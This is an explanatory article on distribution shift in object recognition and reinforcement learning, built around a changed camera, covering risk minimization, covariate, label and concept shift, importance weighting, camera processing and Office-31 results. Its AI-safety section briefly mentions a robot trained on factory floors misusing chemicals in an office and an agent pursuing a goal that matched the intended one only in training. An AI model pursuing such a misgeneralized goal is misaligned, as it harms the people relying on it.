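# Distribution shift in object recognition and reinforcement learning: the example of a changed camera

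## What it means for test data to differ from training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Systems often lose accuracy when the data change, sometimes with no outward sign. A change of camera is one of the clearest examples. It can mean a new device or new settings, the usual subject of research on object recognition, or a camera that someone has moved, the more common subject in robotics.

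A neural network might learn to name office objects (mugs, staplers, desk lamps) from an online shop's photographs, which are sharp, lit in a studio and mostly show objects facing the camera in the same standard way. It might then have to name the same kinds of object in pictures from a cheap webcam, which are small, grainy and off in colour. *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (Saenko, Kulis and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar experiment with 31 categories of object, using product pictures from Amazon and a webcam of 640 by 480 pixels. The classifiers were simpler than today's deep networks and compared pictures by counting small local patterns. One of them gave each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. After learning from 20 Amazon pictures per category, it correctly labelled 33% of other Amazon pictures and 3% of webcam pictures, which is about as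 good as random guessing. Training instead on three labelled webcam pictures per category gave 23% or 43% accuracy on webcam pictures, depending on which of the paper's comparisons is used.

Two other classifiers in the same paper fell from 54% to 20% and from 61% to 19% when the test pictures came from a different source. Lighting, background and viewpoint changed along with the camera, so the camera alone does not account for drops this large. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) summed up reports of the time that training a deep network on a large dataset "reduces, but does not remove, dataset bias", the tendency of each image collection to have its own look.

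### Learning from a sample

In supervised learning, the system receives examples that each pair an input x with its correct label y. In object recognition, x is a grid of pixel values and y is a category such as "mug". The theory treats each pair as an independent random draw from a joint probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of picture and label occurs. This distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) describes how often a picture like x occurs and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given that picture. For photographs of objects, developers have only a sample from P. Nobody can write down the distribution itself, because it would have to encode what people photograph, in what light, and how the lens and sensor render it.

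A model is a function f that takes a picture and returns a label, and a loss function puts a price on each answer. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Under the zero-one loss, risk is the probability of an error, so a model with a risk of 0.39 is right 61% of the time. The ideal would be to find the f with the lowest risk, but computing the risk requires P. Developers therefore minimize the average loss on the n examples they hold, the empirical risk:

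R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This procedure is called empirical risk minimization. Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs proposed it for pattern classification in his 1961 dissertation, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht. For a neural network, f depends on very many adjustable parameters, and training changes them a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the average loss. The zero-one loss can't guide these changes, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every predicted label the same. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, commonly cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct label. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, show for the two-class case that the function with the lowest expected cross-entropy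 returns P(y | x), the true probability of the label given the input, under the distribution that supplied the training data.

That last condition matters for the webcam. If all n examples come from the shop, the empirical risk measures errors only on shop photographs. Any feature that separates mugs from staplers in those photographs can lower it, whether or not the feature is still visible through the webcam's cheap lens.

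### Why a held-out test set works, and where the argument breaks

A flexible model can memorize its training examples, so a low average loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore train on only some of the labelled examples and measure the loss on the rest. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

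1. The developers settle on f before they look at the test examples, so f does not depend on them.
2. The loss on each test example then has an expected value equal to the risk of f under the distribution that produced the test examples.
3. The average of n independent losses lies close to that expected value. For losses between 0 and 1, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality says that the average misses by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 test pictures the measured error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the risk at least 95% of the time, and with 10,000 pictures within 1.4 points.
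4. The pictures that the model meets in use come from the same distribution as the test pictures, so the same risk applies to them.

The argument can fail at its first step if developers try many models and keep the one with the best test score, because their choice then depends on the test examples. Richard Duda and Peter Hart described this fault in 1973 as "training on the testing data".

A new camera leaves the first three steps intact and breaks the fourth. The held-out Amazon pictures go on measuring accuracy on Amazon pictures, as precisely as ever, and collecting more of them sharpens the estimate of a quantity that no longer matters. A little algebra separates the two sources of error. Let Rₛ be the risk on shop photographs, Rₜ the risk on webcam pictures, and R̂ₛ the average loss on the held-out shop photographs. Then

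Rₜ(f) = R̂ₛ(f) + [Rₛ(f) − R̂ₛ(f)] + [Rₜ(f) − Rₛ(f)].

The difference Rₛ − R̂ₛ is sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The difference Rₜ − Rₛ is the effect of the shift, and n does not appear in it. For the better of the two classifiers whose accuracy fell to about 20%, this effect was about 42 percentage points. Without an assumption about how the two distributions are related, no number of shop photographs sets a useful limit on it. Much of the theory of distribution shift consists of proposals for such assumptions.

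The same condition underlies the theorems that bound test error by training error plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. In lecture slides, Daume (2017) lists it first among the assumptions of the best-known of these theorems, under the heading "Assumptions = vulnerabilities". *Patterns, predictions, and actions* states that generalization in the textbook sense is "decidedly not about doing well on data from other sources".

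Overfitting and adversarial examples can look like distribution shift. Overfitting is a gap between performance on the training examples and on new examples from the same distribution, so it can occur with the camera unchanged, and more training data usually reduces it. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often in ways a human can't see, to make a model err, whereas a webcam's blur isn't intended to cause errors.

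### Domains, and what data each setting allows

A domain is a source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels, such as all the photographs from one camera. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write the domain as a variable E and define distribution shift by an inequality:

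P(x, y | E = source) ≠ P(x, y | E = target).

When there are several training domains, a distribution shift means that the target domain differs from every one of them. The inputs, the labels or the relation between them can change, and the remedy depends on which of these changed. This definition is very broad. It includes differences too small to notice and changes that make the task easier, so a shift does not by itself imply a loss of accuracy, which also depends on the model.

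Whoever assembles a dataset partly decides where one domain ends and another begins. The US standards institute NIST published a collection of handwritten digits in which two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high-school students wrote the test digits. The makers of MNIST, the 1998 benchmark, pooled the two groups, reshuffled them and split them again. Training and test digits then shared a distribution, so a good score meant good performance on that particular mixture of employees and students. Decades earlier, Woody Bledsoe had set a harder test using Highleyman's collection of scanned characters. In what may have been the first train-test split, Bledsoe trained on 40 writers, tested on 10 others, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Similarly, photographs from two phones are two domains if one phone's are used for training and the other's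 for testing, but they become a single domain if they are shuffled together before the split.

Researchers name the settings in which they study the problem by the data that a learner may use:

| Setting | Data available for training | With the webcam as target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labelled data from one domain, on the assumption that the model will be used there | Labelled webcam pictures |
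| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and some target data, usually without labels | Labelled shop photographs and unlabelled webcam pictures |
| Domain generalization | Labelled data from several source domains and nothing from the target | Labelled photographs from several other cameras |

Adaptation usually assumes unlabelled target data because pictures are easier to collect than to label. A webcam can record thousands of frames in an hour, but a person then has to say what is in each. The assumption is not strict, though. Saenko and colleagues counted their method as domain adaptation although it used a few labelled pictures from the target, and it could also improve recognition of categories that had no labels in the target. Generalization suits a manufacturer who cannot know which camera a customer will plug in. Robotics has a similar approach called domain randomization. As Paudel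 (2022) describes it in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, developers generate deliberately varied training data, often in simulation, and hope that the conditions the robot later meets will fall within that variation.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts step by step in an environment and learns by trial and error from a numerical score, without being given correct labels. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a household robot would include the position of its arm and of every mug on the table. The robot usually has no direct access to the state. It receives an observation, such as a camera image, and the process that produces observations from states is called the observation mechanism. The agent then takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends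 on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from observations. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Duarte and colleagues give the formal version, the Markov decision process, which is called "partially observable" when the agent cannot see the full state. Reinforcement learning is suited to cases in which the agent does not know the transition probabilities or rewards in advance and must discover them by acting. A classifier that misreads a webcam picture produces one wrong label, but a robot that misreads one may take a wrong action, which changes the pictures it sees next.

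### From sample selection to a safety problem

Statisticians and social scientists encountered this problem well before machine learning researchers did, as a flaw in how people collect samples. A survey researcher can easily reach students at the local university but can hardly reach prisoners. Lenders call their version of the problem reject inference. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its records describe only those whom an earlier model approved. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes both cases, and adds that a dataset can over-represent parts of an observed area when some remote sensors fail more often than others.

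Machine learning researchers studied the subject piecemeal and under several names. In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined "covariate shift" as a change in the inputs alone. Others wrote of concept drift, changing environments, contrast mining or fracture points, often for much the same idea, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained that the inconsistent terms made the literature hard to search. They traced the umbrella term "dataset shift" to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Its preface notes that textbook methods assume identical training and test distributions, and gives the example of a spam filter that took years to build, by which time the spam had changed. In *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter in the volume, the philosopher David Corfield asked what it means to say that two sets of data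 come from different distributions. He connected this to the old philosophical question of when past experience justifies conclusions about a new time or place, which seems to require background knowledge that the data do not contain. As late as 2010, Saenko and colleagues wrote that object recognition research had largely overlooked the problem, which language researchers were already studying.

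In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed distribution shift as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Their running example is a cleaning robot that was trained on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or tries to wash an office pet with soap the first time it meets one. They also described a speech recognizer that was trained on clean recordings and did badly on noisy ones, yet often remained highly confident in its mistakes, a problem some of them had seen themselves. They wanted a model that moves from a training distribution p₀ to a different distribution p* to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They wrote that most systems came with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", which guaranteed good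 performance only if the two distributions were identical, a condition they considered rare in practice and difficult to check.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that reinforcement learning would complicate the problem, but noted that an agent, unlike a classifier, can act to reduce its uncertainty, for example by moving closer to a speaker when it is unsure of what it hears. Later safety researchers also worried that an agent may stay competent after a shift but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Liu and colleagues have since objected that discussions of shift and safety tend to treat distribution shift as a single phenomenon, even though its different causes are relevant to different safety problems.

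## Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of pictures and labels factors by class as well as by picture:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

The second product combines how often each class occurs with what its members look like. Researchers sort distribution shifts by which factor changes between the source distribution Pₛ and the target distribution Pₜ.

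| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example with office objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each picture occurs | The probability of each label given the picture | More of the pictures show their object close up |
| Label shift | P(y), how often each class occurs | The appearance of each class | The office buys more mugs and fewer staplers, of the same kinds as before |
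| Concept shift | The probability of a label given the same picture | In stricter definitions, P(x) | The shop starts to list insulated mugs as "flasks" |

These definitions follow the formal ones of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who use the stricter version of concept shift. They considered it impossible at the time to solve problems in which both factors of a product change at once. The 2025 paper *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model estimates.

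The names for these shifts are still unsettled. "Prior probability shift", "target shift" and "prevalence shift" all mean label shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y | x) held fixed. But if P(y | x) is fixed, P(y) can change only if P(x) changes, so this is a kind of covariate shift.

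### Label shift: the same pictures in a different mix

A classifier that correctly labels 90% of dogs and 60% of cats is right on 75% of an even mix, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. If the share of cats rises to 80%, its accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%, even though the animals look the same and the classifier recognizes each kind as well as before. The share of its "dog" labels that are correct also falls, from 69% to 36%, because mislabelled cats now outnumber correctly labelled dogs.

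So label shift also changes P(y | x), and under the looser definition it counts as concept shift too. This change is easy to correct when the new proportions are known. By Bayes' rule,

Pₜ(y | x) is proportional to Pₛ(y | x) · Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y).

The ratio Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y) is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for cats and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for dogs. A blurry picture that had a 40% chance of showing a cat in the even mix now has a 73% chance, so the best answer changes from "dog" to "cat" without retraining.

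The new proportions are usually unknown. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed how to estimate them from unlabelled target data and the outputs of almost any fixed classifier. The classifier labels 60% of cats and 10% of dogs as "cat", so if c is the share of cats in the new pictures, the share labelled "cat" is 0.6c + 0.1(1 − c). If half of the new pictures are labelled "cat", then c = 0.8. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations. It has a unique solution if the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier gives each label for each true class, is invertible. The method also requires every class in the target to occur in the training data.

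The estimate is reliable only if each class looks the same as before. Suppose that the pictures are still half cats and half dogs, but a new camera blurs them so that the classifier answers "cat" for 70% of cats and 30% of dogs. Half of its answers are again "cat". The method would wrongly estimate 80% cats, and the correction would then push the classifier towards "cat". *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes this confusion in hospitals, where a new scanner and a rise in disease can alter a model's outputs in similar ways but need different remedies. The problem is general because many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the same unlabelled inputs, so those inputs alone cannot determine which distribution is correct (Tasche, 2023). Researchers often decide by asking what causes what.

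### Why the direction of causation matters

Some prediction problems run from cause to effect. In an example from the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, x is a person's recent smoking habits and y is whether they develop lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban may cause covariate shift, because it may change how much people smoke but gives no reason to expect a different risk for someone whose habits stay the same.

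In other problems, the model predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call these problems "anticausal" and give the example of handwritten digits, where a person intends to write a 7 and the intention produces the image. They assume that the mechanism turning causes into effects is independent of how often each cause occurs. P(x) can then change without changing P(y | x) if the input causes the label, and P(y) can change without changing P(x | y) if the label causes the input. The second case is label shift. Lipton and colleagues treat object recognition as a problem where the label causes the input, since objects cause pictures. A change in the pictures must then come from a change in P(y) or in P(x | y), and P(y | x) depends on both. Covariate shift is therefore a less natural assumption for recognizing objects than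 for predicting cancer from smoking.

The argument also implies that extra unlabelled inputs should not help a learner when x causes y, because P(x) then contains no information about P(y | x). In anticausal problems they may help. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction against published results for methods that use unlabelled data to help predict a number. The extra data reduced the error on all seven datasets they had judged anticausal (p = 0.016) and made little difference on the nine they had judged causal (p = 0.65). The samples are small and they sorted the datasets by judgement, although they did so before the analysis. If the prediction is right, unlabelled webcam pictures may help to adapt a recognizer.

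The causal direction between image and label can depend on where the labels come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. Editing a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result from the photograph is anticausal. It could change the verdict of a dermatologist who looks at the photograph and calls it "suspicious", so predicting that verdict is causal. By the same test, a shop's catalogue entry for a mug is a cause of the picture, while a label from a worker who sees only the picture is an effect of it.

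### Importance weighting, and why it needs overlap

If a shift really is covariate shift, a developer can estimate the target risk from labelled source data. Shimodaira proposed the method in 2000. Starting from the definition of the risk,

Rₜ(f) = Σ Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x) · loss(f(x), y)

= Σ Pₜ(x) · Pₛ(y | x) · loss(f(x), y), because P(y | x) has not changed,

= Σ Pₛ(x) · Pₛ(y | x) · w(x) · loss(f(x), y), with w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x).

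The last line is an average over the source distribution, with each example weighted by its importance weight w(x). The sums run over all pictures and labels. Estimating the weights requires pictures from both domains but no target labels.

Suppose that 90% of the training pictures show objects in daylight and 10% in lamplight, but that both kinds are equally common in use. A model misclassifies 5% of the daylight pictures and 30% of the lamplit ones, so its error rate is 7.5% in training conditions and 17.5% in use. The weights are 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 for daylight and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for lamplight. The weighted average over the training distribution is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17.5%, which matches the error rate in use. The weighted estimate is noisier, however, because the lamplit pictures make up a tenth of the sample but carry half of the weight.

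The third line of the derivation divides by Pₛ(x), which must be above zero wherever Pₜ(x) is. This means that the support of the source distribution, the set of cases it can produce, must cover the support of the target distribution. If it does not, the weighted average leaves out every target picture that the source cannot produce. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that this average then underestimates the target risk of every model, provided the loss is always positive, as cross-entropy is.

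In the extreme case, no picture from one camera could have come from the other, for instance because every webcam picture contains a grain that the shop's camera never produces. Each shop photograph then has Pₜ(x) = 0 and a weight of zero, so the weighted loss is zero for every model, even one that labels everything "stapler". Comparing pictures by summary features instead of raw pixels may restore some overlap, but this assumes that the features keep whatever matters for the label.

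Without overlap between the training and target data, weighting is no longer guaranteed to work, but it may still work. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on points from the left half of a square and tested them on the whole square. Ordinary weighting worked well for one arrangement of the two classes and failed completely for another. Their own method worked for both, but it also trained directly on a few labelled target examples, including some from the right half.

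Weighting can also lose its effect in deep networks. In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey argued that weighting mainly helps a model that is too simple to fit all the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The weights determine where the line fits best. A large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't need this compromise. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of pictures labelled "dog". Penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) restored part of the effect, but the developer must then guess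 how strong a penalty gives the intended weighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect also faded on similar pictures.

### Is a changed camera "just" covariate shift?

Many authors classify a change of camera as covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), for example, says that covariate shift is common in medical imaging because scanners differ, and defines it as a shift in which P(y | x) stays the same. Classifying a camera change this way therefore assumes that the change does not affect P(y | x).

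Suppose the task is to name the colour of a mug, and red and brown mugs are equally common. A good camera shows red mugs as red patches and brown mugs as dark patches, while a dim camera shows both as the same dark patch. The probability that a dark patch is a brown mug is therefore 1 with the good camera and 1/2 with the dim one. P(y | x) has changed, although nobody has redefined "red" or "brown". A model trained with the good camera will call every mug in the dim camera's pictures brown and be wrong half the time. Neither reweighting its training data nor using a better model can help, because red and brown mugs look identical in those pictures.

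P(y | x) can change even when no information is lost. A slightly better camera might render red mugs as the old dark patch and brown mugs as nearly black. Someone who knows this camera can still tell the colours apart perfectly, but the old model is wrong about every red mug. The covariate-shift claim therefore requires that the label can still be read from the picture by the same rule as before. That is plausible when the task is to tell mugs from staplers and the new camera is only a little softer or bluer, since the shapes survive, but it becomes doubtful as the change grows. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) photographed pictures on a screen under different lighting and exposure settings. They call the resulting changes covariate shifts, but also report that some shots lost essential visual features. Moving a camera can have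 the same effect, since a mug may look just like a tumbler from an angle that hides its handle.

A more careful description adds a third variable z for the physical scene, which nobody observes directly. The label depends on z, and the camera turns z into x. Storkey called a change in this last step "domain shift" and gave two cameras with different brightness curves as an example. P(y | z) stays the same, but P(y | x) generally changes. Castro and colleagues call this kind of shift "acquisition shift" and separate it from "population shift", a change in P(z). Both occur in one of their examples, where developers train a model on scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner, and hospitals then use it with weaker scanners on patients of other ages. Population shift leaves the learned rule valid where the training data cover the new patients, whereas acquisition shift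 requires a method that removes or ignores the differences between scanners.

Whether P(y | x) changes also depends on where the labels come from. If a worker labels the dim pictures by sight and, as before, calls every dark patch brown, P(y | x) has not changed. The old model would then get a perfect score on a test with those labels, even though it misnamed half of the mugs.

If the two cameras never produce the same picture, the question of whether P(y | x) has changed has no answer, because a conditional probability is defined only for inputs that can occur, and no input occurs in both domains. Chen and Xia (2026) prove a general version of this point in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* and propose a solution. They use optimal transport to pair source inputs with target inputs so that the distance within pairs is small overall, and then compare the labels within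 each pair. The result depends on how one measures distance. Comparing raw pixels, for example, might pair a dim picture of a red mug with a good picture of a brown one.

### Known groups in new proportions

The daylight and lamplight example is also a subpopulation shift, in which the data come from several groups g and only the proportions of the groups change:

P(x, y) = Σ P(g) · P(x, y | g), summed over the groups.

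The groups might be kinds of lighting, hospitals or models of phone. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, applying it to a change in P(y), the case where the groups are the classes themselves.

Every group in the target also occurs in the training data, so overlap is guaranteed and the weights are Pₜ(g) / Pₛ(g). The overall error rate also cannot exceed that of the worst group, so the model with error rates of 5% and 30% cannot do worse than 30%, whatever the mix of daylight and lamplight. This limit does not apply to a new domain, such as a phone with no pictures in the training data.

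Subpopulation shift need not be covariate shift. Suppose the good camera and the dim one both supply training pictures of the mugs. If one picture in ten comes from the dim camera, a dark patch has a 9% probability of being a red mug. If half the pictures do, the probability is 33%. If the model is also told which camera took each picture, the probability it has to learn no longer depends on the mix of cameras.

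### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

"Out-of-distribution" can describe a picture of a familiar class that looks different, such as a stapler in a grainy webcam picture, or a picture of a class the model was never trained on, such as a hedgehog on the desk. Baek and colleagues call the first kind covariate-shifted and the second semantically shifted. The model should still label the stapler "stapler", but it has no correct label for the hedgehog, so the best it can do is flag the picture or decline to answer.

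Some recent texts still group new classes with other kinds of shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "feature shift" both for the arrival of new classes and for the case of a model trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained by day and used at night, but uses the addition of a new class as an example of label shift. A new class does change P(y), but the corrections for label shift cannot handle it, because Pₛ(y) is zero for that class and the ratio Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y) is therefore undefined.

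The ambiguity affects software for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, since researchers developed most of these detectors to find new classes. Baek and colleagues applied three of them to a network trained on 200 everyday categories. The scores clearly separated ordinary test pictures from pictures of textures, which belonged to none of the categories. Familiar pictures rephotographed under different light and camera settings had scores across the whole range between the two groups. Earlier studies had counted such pictures either all as in-distribution or all as out-of-distribution, and either choice would produce many errors here. Baek and colleagues prefer a definition by Averly and Chao, under which a picture of a familiar class is in-distribution if the model labels it correctly and out-of-distribution otherwise. The same webcam picture can therefore be in-distribution for one model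 and out-of-distribution for another, and determining which requires knowing the correct label.

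## What changes when the camera changes

A camera turns a physical scene into a file in several steps, and two cameras aimed at the same mug can differ at every step. Later processing can reverse a step only if different inputs always give different outputs. The dim camera gave the same output for the red and brown mugs.

### From light to file

Light first passes through the lens and its aperture, the opening that limits how much light gets in. In *Mobile Computational Photography*, Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) estimate that a phone's small aperture collects about a hundredth of the light that a typical digital SLR does. A wide aperture can also keep a mug sharp while blurring the desk behind it, whereas a phone's small one leaves nearly everything sharp, including background clutter. Lenses darken the edges of the picture too, but manufacturers can correct this with a brightness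 map measured in the factory. Blur is harder to correct, because sharpening makes edges look crisper but can't restore detail that has become fainter than the noise.

The sensor behind the lens is a grid of light-sensitive elements, usually one per pixel, that convert photons into electric charge. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. With 10,000 photons the variation is 1% of the signal, and with a hundredth of that light it is 10%. This variation, called shot noise, appears as grain in the picture. It comes from the light itself, so even a perfect sensor would record it. The electronics add more noise. Each pixel can also hold only a limited charge, and it records any light above that limit as the same maximum value. Pale lettering on a white mug can vanish this way in bright sun, and darkening the picture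 afterwards only turns the blank area grey. According to Delbracio and colleagues, an SLR can encode between 4,096 and 16,384 brightness levels per pixel, and a typical phone can encode 1,024.

The shutter speed determines how long the sensor collects light. A longer exposure reduces noise relative to the signal but blurs anything that moves. The ISO setting controls a gain that multiplies the recorded signal, noise included, so a higher setting makes a dark picture brighter but not cleaner. Phones usually adjust these settings to the light, so the same phone may take clean pictures by a window and grainy ones in a corridor.

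A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, then turns the sensor's readings into a picture. The order of its steps varies, but they usually include these:

| Step | What it does | What later processing cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the chip estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels | The loss of patterns finer than the mosaic of filters |
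| White balance | Scales the three colours so that a white mug looks white under a yellow lamp | Very little, unless the scaling pushes a colour past its maximum |
| Colour conversion | Translates the sensor's own colours into standard ones, usually with a 3 × 3 matrix | Very little, with the same exception |
| Noise reduction | Averages pixels that seem to belong together | The loss of faint texture that looked like noise |
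| Tone mapping | Brightens shadows and compresses highlights to suit a screen | Little if one known curve applies everywhere, apart from rounding |
| JPEG compression | Rounds off fine detail to save space | The rounding |

*A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) makes the same distinction. In its baseline, colour correction and tone mapping are invertible, so demosaicing and noise reduction are the main sources of distortion before compression. But most modern processors adjust tones locally, as *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) explains. The same sensor reading can therefore come out light in one part of a picture and dark in another, and no single curve can reverse that.

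JPEG describes each small block of the picture as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is usually largest for the fine patterns. If the step size for a fine pattern is 20, JPEG stores strengths of 12 and 28 as 20, and a strength of 9 as zero.

Much of the variation between devices comes from this processing. The colour response of the filters is specific to a sensor's make and model, and many of the algorithms are trade secrets. Two manufacturers can buy the same chip and tune it to give their pictures different looks. Phones also tend to merge a burst of frames into one picture, while SLRs commonly process a single frame.

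A recognition system then usually shrinks the picture. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, squeezed every picture into a square of 256 by 256 pixels and used the central 224 by 224. Each pixel of that square replaces about 186 pixels of a 4288 × 2848 SLR picture, but fewer than five of a 640 × 480 webcam picture. Shrinking removes detail that only the SLR recorded, and it can also reduce noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. Both effects make the pictures the network receives from a good camera and a poor one more alike than the original files a person would see.

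### Sensor shift, viewpoint shift and accompanying changes

All of these differences, from the lens to the JPEG file, are sensor shift because they come from hardware, exposure settings or image processing. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Deep Vision for Real and Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) simulated five of them in computer-generated street scenes: colour fringes from the lens, blur, exposure, noise and colour temperature. Training object detectors on the altered scenes narrowed the performance gap between synthetic and real pictures of city streets, which suggests that the lack of realistic sensor effects had caused part of that gap.

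Viewpoint shift comes from a change in the camera's position or angle. If someone knocks a robot's camera sideways, the noise and colours stay the same, but the mug moves across the picture, looks larger or smaller, and its handle may be hidden. A new camera can cause both kinds of shift. For instance, a photographer with a wider lens has to stand closer to fill the frame with the mug, which changes the perspective.

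When the camera changes, the photographer, room and surrounding objects tend to change too. Carlucci (2019), in *Learning to see across Domains and Modalities*, compared web pictures of staplers and water bottles with a robot's pictures of the same kinds of objects, and found that framing, lighting, resolution and background clutter all differed. Only some of these differences are due to the camera. Swapping the camera on a fixed tripod produces sensor shift, and moving the tripod produces viewpoint shift. Rearranging the desk in front of it produces neither, but may reduce a model's accuracy just as much. In the notation used earlier, the first two changes affect how the scene z becomes the picture x, and the third changes P(z).

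### The Office dataset

The shop and webcam pictures in the experiment by Saenko and colleagues come from Office, a dataset they built to study such shifts. It is also called Office-31, after its 31 categories, and it became the standard test of domain adaptation. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen (2021) reviewed 14 papers on the subject from a leading 2020 conference in *Adaptiope* and found that 78% of them reported results on Office-31.

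Office has three domains. The Amazon domain holds 2,817 product pictures, about 90 per category. For the other two, Saenko and colleagues chose five objects per category and photographed them from several angles in real surroundings, with both a digital SLR and a simple webcam. Later studies report 795 webcam pictures and 498 SLR pictures, though the original paper reports 423 SLR pictures. The SLR pictures are sharp and have little noise.

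Saenko and colleagues described the change from SLR to webcam as a very controlled test because both cameras photographed the same 155 objects. However, the two sets of images differ in size, so their views cannot all be paired one to one, and some viewpoint shift probably remains as well as the change of camera.

The 2010 classifier did little better than guessing when it went from Amazon to webcam pictures, but it lost less accuracy between the webcam and the SLR. After training on SLR pictures, it labelled 31% of other SLR pictures correctly and 25% of webcam pictures. After training on webcam pictures, its accuracy fell from 34% on other webcam pictures to 14% on SLR pictures. The researchers had converted every picture to greyscale, so the webcam's poor colours can explain little of either drop. They had also taken the classifier's vocabulary of 800 local patterns from Amazon pictures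 alone, so the vocabulary may not have suited either camera.

### What deep networks changed

Donahue and colleagues described the Office pictures using the inner layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled web photographs. With these features, a simple classifier trained on SLR pictures labelled 91% of webcam pictures correctly, compared with 39% for the older local patterns. The researchers called the shift between the two cameras "largely non-existent" for their features. When the classifier was trained on Amazon pictures instead, the new features raised its accuracy on webcam pictures from 11% to only 52%. Both sets of features were tested on the same pictures from the same cameras, so the size of a camera's effect depends partly on the model.

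Later studies, which trained on all the source pictures, found the same pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without adaptation to the target. The CaffeNet results come from *Learning the Roots of Visual Domain Shift* (Tommasi, Lanzi and colleagues, 2016), and the results for ResNet-50, a deeper network, come from Ringwald and Stiefelhagen.

| Trained on → used on | CaffeNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, cleaned Amazon pictures |
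|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam → SLR | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| SLR → webcam | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Amazon → SLR | 62.0 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
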